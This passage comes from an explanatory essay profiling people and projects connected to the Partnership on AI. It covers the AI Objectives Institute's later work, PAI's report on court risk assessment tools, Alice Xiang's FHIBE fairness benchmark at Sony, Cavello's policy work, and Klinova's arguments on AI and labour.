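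Eckersley's homepage, *About Peter Eckersley*, described the institute's subject as "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". Some readers took this for a political programme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the institute harmful in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, a LessWrong post about a funder of AI safety work. In the comments he said that the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He strongly opposed that agenda, and he also thought nobody should do this for any agenda, because factions would then fight over AI.

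Eckersley replied that the group was "trying quite hard to avoid having an inherent object-level political agenda" and wanted advice from people with other politics. He wrote that the institute wanted to work out whether and how to add missing incentives to markets, not to dismantle them. He conceded that its first publications had probably put too much weight on what markets leave out, and that it had said too little about how taxes, subsidies and regulations also aim at imperfect targets and can do harm. He thought left and right disagree partly because they differ over which kind of failure is more likely. Mowshowitz answered that if the institute had no agenda, its communications were "highly misleading", though he was willing to talk.

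Another commenter criticized the comparison itself, arguing that a market has no source code in which someone could set an objective. The commenter described a market as people trading for their own reasons, and attributed its bad outcomes to situations in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. The commenter also asked what the institute would add to the large economics literature on market and government failure.

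This objection is harder to answer than the charge of bias. Governments can change what a market produces, for example by taxing pollution, so the comparison can be useful even if no market literally has a goal. But economists have studied such taxes for a century without help from AI. Eckersley's theorems also make neutrality difficult. If no single ranking of outcomes satisfies everyone's intuitions, choosing which incentives are "missing" is partly a political decision. He seems to have recognized this, since he allowed that the institute might take positions on how a society should choose its economic goals.

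### The institute after Eckersley

Eckersley died on 2 September 2022, soon after he was diagnosed with colon cancer. Deger Turan, who had founded a company that forecast shifts in public opinion, became the institute's first president and chief executive, according to the Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan*. Brittney Gallagher was also one of the institute's leaders.

Under them the institute moved towards practical tools. The best known, Talk to the City, helps officials and organisations understand what a large group of people thinks. It collects written answers to open questions, sorts them into distinct viewpoints, and gives each viewpoint a chatbot that users can question. The institute suggested using it to make decisions in trade unions and to find out what people in refugee camps need. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records a recommended grant of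 $500,000 for this tool and another project, Moral Mirror.

Long written answers contain reasons that a poll with fixed options would miss. The chatbots are riskier, because a language model used to represent a group of refugees can produce a plausible opinion that none of them holds. The institute accepted that language models were not reliable enough for some uses and planned to begin with small experiments.

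It was also building a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design that splits a problem among human and AI components, limits what each can do, and has people supervise the connections between them. The idea is similar to Eckersley's advice that an uncertain machine should ask for help.

In 2024 Turan and two colleagues from the institute, Bruno Marnette and Colleen McKenzie, wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* with eleven other researchers, including Curtis and Iyer. They proposed fifteen directions for research and wanted to connect two groups that had often quarrelled, one worried about the unfairness of present systems and the other about losing control of future ones. "Sociotechnical" means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The proposals include clearer legal liability, support for whistleblowers at AI companies,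 and tests of the reward models that companies use to train chatbots.

Their first proposal returns to Eckersley's problem. They wrote that formal methods can combine many people's preferences into an objective, but cannot settle who gets a say or how to measure and combine those preferences. Institutions, they argued, have to decide that through negotiation. They also warned of "democracy washing", in which a company consults the public but keeps all the power. But they dropped ideas that won little support, along with those that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing corporate structures. This made the agenda easier to agree on, but it falls far short of transforming capitalism.

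Turan left in 2024 to run Metaculus, the forecasting site that Wainwright had co-founded, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*. McKenzie has served as the institute's executive director. In August 2026, MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)* still listed Turan as president of "AIO", apparently a typo for AOI, but the biography on the same page described him as a former president.

The institute has continued on a small scale. Its newsletter came out in September and December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026, according to Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter*. One of its projects, Markets as Learning Optimizers, compares how AI and social systems optimise, much as Eckersley intended. Its fundraising page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, still mentions markets and bureaucracies alongside AI, but now includes "free markets" among the means of serving human objectives.

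## Fairness and labour researchers at Sony, in the US Senate and at the United Nations

PAI's first research report, published in April 2019, examined software already used in American courts to score how risky a defendant is. Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician who explained the report to the press, led PAI's research on fairness, transparency and accountability before moving to Sony. Two of her colleagues, B Cavello and Katya Klinova, worked on AI and labour. Cavello later went to the US Senate and Klinova to the United Nations.

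### Risk scores in court

A risk assessment tool uses facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal record and questionnaire answers, to produce a score for how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. California had just passed a law, Senate Bill 10, that would replace cash bail with such tools, and supporters hoped it would keep more people out of jail before trial.

PAI's staff wrote *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* with help from 30 to 40 member organisations, and concluded that no court should detain someone based on a score without a prompt individual hearing. Eckersley said the available tools were "not suitable for deciding to detain or continue to detain individuals", according to PYMNTS's *AI Law Enforcement Tools Could Be Inaccurate*. PAI was more open to the automatic release of people with low scores, because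 the United States jails so many people. Nearly everyone it consulted agreed about existing tools but disagreed about whether a better one could ever justify detention without a hearing.

The report set ten minimum requirements:

1. The training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict.
2. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model.
3. Different risks must get separate scores, so that a likely missed court date does not look like a danger to the public.
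4. Judges, lawyers and defendants must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool reached it.
5. The tool must show how uncertain each prediction is.
6. Users must attend training on the tool's limits.
7. Policymakers must settle questions of policy, such as how high a risk justifies detention.
8. Outside researchers must be able to examine the design and the training data.
9. Courts must keep records that let defendants check and contest their scores.
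10. Jurisdictions must keep auditing the tools, under an independent body, for as long as they use them.

The first requirement is hard to meet because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. Developers use arrests instead, and arrests partly reflect where police look. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups use it at similar rates. A tool trained on those arrests can predict future arrests accurately and still mispredict crime. Surveys of crime victims could help correct the data, but Partnership on AI knew of no tool whose developers had made such a correction and shown that it worked.

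The second requirement runs into a conflict between two reasonable ideas of fairness. One is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that 60% of the people with a score of 60% reoffend, whatever their group. The other is that people who will not reoffend should face the same chance of a wrong "high risk" label in every group. With made-up numbers, suppose that 60% of the people a tool labels high risk reoffend, and 20% of those it labels low risk:

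| Group of 100 people | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | People who do not reoffend | Of these, wrongly labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| B | 20 | 80 | 72 | 8 (11%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet harmless people in group A are three times as likely to be labelled wrongly. When the groups reoffend at different rates, developers cannot remove both kinds of unfairness unless the tool predicts perfectly. PAI did not choose between them, but it advised against tools that do extremely badly on either measure and said the choice was partly legal and ethical. Eckersley had drawn a similar conclusion from his theorems, that mathematics shows which principles conflict but people still have to decide which to give up.

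Even a fair risk score can mislead a judge. On a five-point scale, people tend to assume the top category means a risk of 80% or more. In a study of one pretrial tool, only 35% of defendants in the top category missed court or were arrested again before trial.

Xiang told VentureBeat that no available tool met the requirements. She said PAI had started with criminal justice because a person's liberty was at stake, and that people had adopted the tools to repair "very broken systems", not out of malice. PAI also thought it was not enough for the tools to do better than biased judges. Most of the people it consulted wanted governments to compare the tools with other reforms, which might reduce detention without scoring anyone.

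In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), Arnold Ventures, a leading promoter of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with PAI's principles but also defended "validated, evidence-based" tools. PAI doubted that any existing tool would meet all ten requirements, but it did not grade individual tools, so a promoter could endorse the list without conceding that a particular tool fell short. California's voters rejected Senate Bill 10 in 2020, in a referendum that the bail bond industry had paid to bring about, so it would be a stretch to credit PAI with the result.

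### Two jobs at Sony

In 2014, Xiang was a data scientist building her first commercial machine learning model. She knew that her data underrepresented some people but had no systematic way to find or fix the resulting bias, she recalled in Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024). She then went to law school. At PAI, she saw companies run into the same obstacles and wanted to see from the inside how one company dealt with them.

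She announced her move in Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021), where she wrote that AI ethics would never have "a simple checklist". One reason she gave was that auditing a system for bias requires knowing people's race or sex, which privacy and discrimination law can make difficult to collect or use.

As global head of AI governance and a vice president, she now leads the team that sets AI policy across Sony Group's businesses. She is also a lead research scientist, running a laboratory that works on responsible AI for the creative industries and on creators' rights, according to Sony AI's *Alice Xiang*. Her governance office reviews ethics assessments from Sony's business and research teams, so she can see which problems come up in real products and apply her laboratory's methods to them.

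Xiang discussed this work on an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026). According to the producers' summary, she thinks governance, "not just principles", is now the real challenge, and measuring fairness is often harder than fixing it. Sony has had ethics guidelines since 2018, but someone still has to turn a word like "fairness" into a test, find data for the test and decide what happens to a product that does badly. PAI had wanted an independent body to oversee audits of court software. Xiang's office, by contrast, is part of the company whose products it assesses. This gives it better access than an outsider would have, but the public has to rely on Sony's own account of the results.

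### The FHIBE benchmark

Her largest research project began with a problem she had noticed at PAI. Developers need pictures of many kinds of people to test a vision system for bias, but most public collections came from the web without their subjects' consent. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), she said that developers who wanted to be more ethical had to start with unethical data.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured provided most of the descriptions themselves, including their pronouns, ancestry and hair type. Earlier researchers had often guessed such details from the photograph.

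The team hired three data vendors to find participants. Everyone pictured had to be an adult and sign a consent form covering the use of their biometric data and the publication of their image. The form was written to meet European privacy law. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as it can. The team barred vendors from paying participants to recruit others, because that might pressure people to sign. It also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, then checked every picture by hand.

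Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum.

The team tested existing models on eight specialised tasks, including finding faces, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and estimating body position. It also tested two general models that connect images with text, including CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. When choosing from a set of descriptions, CLIP assigned a gender-neutral label with a probability of 0.69 to people who use "he" and 0.38 to people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues took this to mean that the model treats men as the default.

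The detailed descriptions also help explain why a model fails. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the team traced the gap to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer who knows this can make the model cope better with changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more images of women's faces, which would mean gathering more personal data.

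In another test, where models had to find people in pictures, they did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE and on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. For one of the models, the difference by skin tone disappeared in images where most of the body was visible. A single figure for racial bias can therefore depend heavily on how the people in the test images are posed.

FHIBE has several limits:

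- **Small groups.** Dividing people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone at once produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Many are too small to support firm conclusions.
- **Easier pictures.** People tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped images in many tasks, so a good result may not carry over to a crowded street.
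- **Fraud.** Some participants seem to have submitted other people's photographs. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. It removed those too, but at that rate several dozen more could remain. Higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit may have encouraged the cheating.
- **Cost.** The vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, and checking, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, before the salaries of the 25 people who worked on it at various times.

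CLIP was more than four years old when the paper came out, so its results are weak evidence about the newest systems, though developers can run the same tests on those. The benchmark also doesn't settle the argument that led Access Now to leave PAI. A face recognition system that works equally well on everyone may be fairer, but it is also better at surveillance. Xiang has written about this tension between privacy and fairness, and FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train systems that classify people by race or gender.

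### Data nihilism

FHIBE is also Xiang's answer to a wider complaint, which she made in *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?*, that people's data "means everything to AI developers yet almost nothing to us". By data nihilism she means the belief that personal data has lost its value because people have lost control of it. She cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data and 73% thought they had little or no control over it. She thinks resignation is a rational response to those conditions but dangerous, because it lets a few companies collect the wealth that everyone's data produces.

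She argues that developers can respect people's rights and still keep up in AI, and she offers her team's work as proof that they can obtain data with consent and fair pay. She wants researchers and regulators to design opt-in and opt-out systems that give people real control.

FHIBE proves this for testing a model, but training one is much harder. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which would cost $4.3 billion at the $10.75 per image that Sony's vendors charged. FHIBE's images were unusually expensive because of their detailed descriptions, but even at the $1.08 per image of GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects, 400 million would cost over $400 million. Xiang accepts that the method does not yet scale. She told AIhub that the two sides might "meet in the middle", with developers learning to train on less data while others learn to collect it ethically for less money.

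Her employer has a stake in this argument because Sony owns film and music businesses, which would gain if AI companies had to pay for the work they use. That doesn't make her wrong, and the project held Sony to the same standard at some expense. But a company with no catalogue to protect might find consent less attractive.

### B Cavello and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

After PAI, B Cavello became a congressional fellow in the office of Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Wyden was the main Senate sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to test their products for bias, as Sony chose to do.

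Cavello, who uses "they", was a director at the card game company Exploding Kittens and then worked for IBM's AI division. At PAI they were a programme lead on AI's effects on labour and the economy, according to TechCongress' *b Cavello*.

Wyden and his allies first introduced the bill in 2019 and rewrote it in 2022. The later version covered automated systems that help make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies would have had to assess each system's effects before and after deploying it, including whether it worked worse for some groups than others. They would have sent summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which would have published some of the information. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in later sessions, but Congress has not passed it.

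The bill reflected PAI's view that someone has to keep checking a system once it is in use. It was stronger in that companies could not have refused assessment, but weaker in that they would mostly have assessed themselves. Cavello's part in the bill is unclear. Their TechCongress biography lists algorithmic accountability among the subjects they supported in Wyden's office, along with privacy, labour and disability rights, but does not mention the bill.

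Cavello now directs work on emerging technologies at Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, and sits on the board of Metagov, a nonprofit that studies how online communities govern themselves. Cavello wants ordinary people to help govern technology, according to Aspen Digital's *B Cavello*. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI called for "pacing" AI research in 2026, Cavello responded with an essay titled "It's not the speed, it's the direction". Steven Adler's warnings about OpenAI had been largely about speed. But a slower industry could still build things that leave most people worse off, which was the concern of PAI's labour programme.

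### Katya Klinova and the direction of AI

Klinova, who led that programme, argued that developers, investors and governments can steer AI towards tools that make workers more productive and away from tools that merely replace them.

Her argument draws on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation takes work away from people, but it can also create work elsewhere, because when a machine makes something much cheaper, customers can spend the savings on other things that people have to produce. "So-so technologies" replace workers but create very little new work. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour and a self-checkout machine does the same work for $19. The shop will buy the machine to save a dollar an hour, and the cashier will lose the whole wage. Prices will hardly fall, so almost no new work will appear. If the machine cost $2 an hour, the cashier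 would still lose the job, but the savings could pay for a good deal of work elsewhere.

A shop that replaces a cashier with a machine has no reason to consider the cashier's loss, so a market can produce too many machines that replace workers. Klinova wanted AI companies to consider such losses while they could still change a design. PAI's Shared Prosperity Guidelines, which came out of her programme in 2023, ask developers and employers to look for signs that a system will help or harm workers. Like PAI's other guidance, they are voluntary. This is a particular weakness here because a company that sells labour-saving software would give up sales by following them.

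Some economists doubt that anyone can sort technologies this way. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have argued that a tool that replaces one worker's skill often gives another worker an opportunity. Satellite navigation made the London taxi driver's memorised map less valuable, but it also let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A developer trying to protect skilled drivers might never have built satellite navigation.

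Their point makes a simple rule against replacing people harder to rely on, though it matters less for a true so-so technology, which gives hardly anyone a new opportunity. A bigger difficulty for Klinova may be AI that does the work far better and more cheaply than a person, and so isn't a so-so technology. Society as a whole gains from it, and the displaced worker needs a share of that gain more than a differently designed system.

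Governments can provide that share through taxes and benefits, but mostly within their own borders. If software built in California replaces call centre workers in Manila, the Philippines cannot easily tax the profits. The case for steering is strongest in such situations, since it may be the only protection those workers get.

Klinova now works on AI at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, UN Global Pulse, which helps UN agencies use data and AI in development and humanitarian work. There she can help build some of the alternatives she tried to persuade companies to build when she was at PAI, for people who are rarely software companies' most profitable customers.
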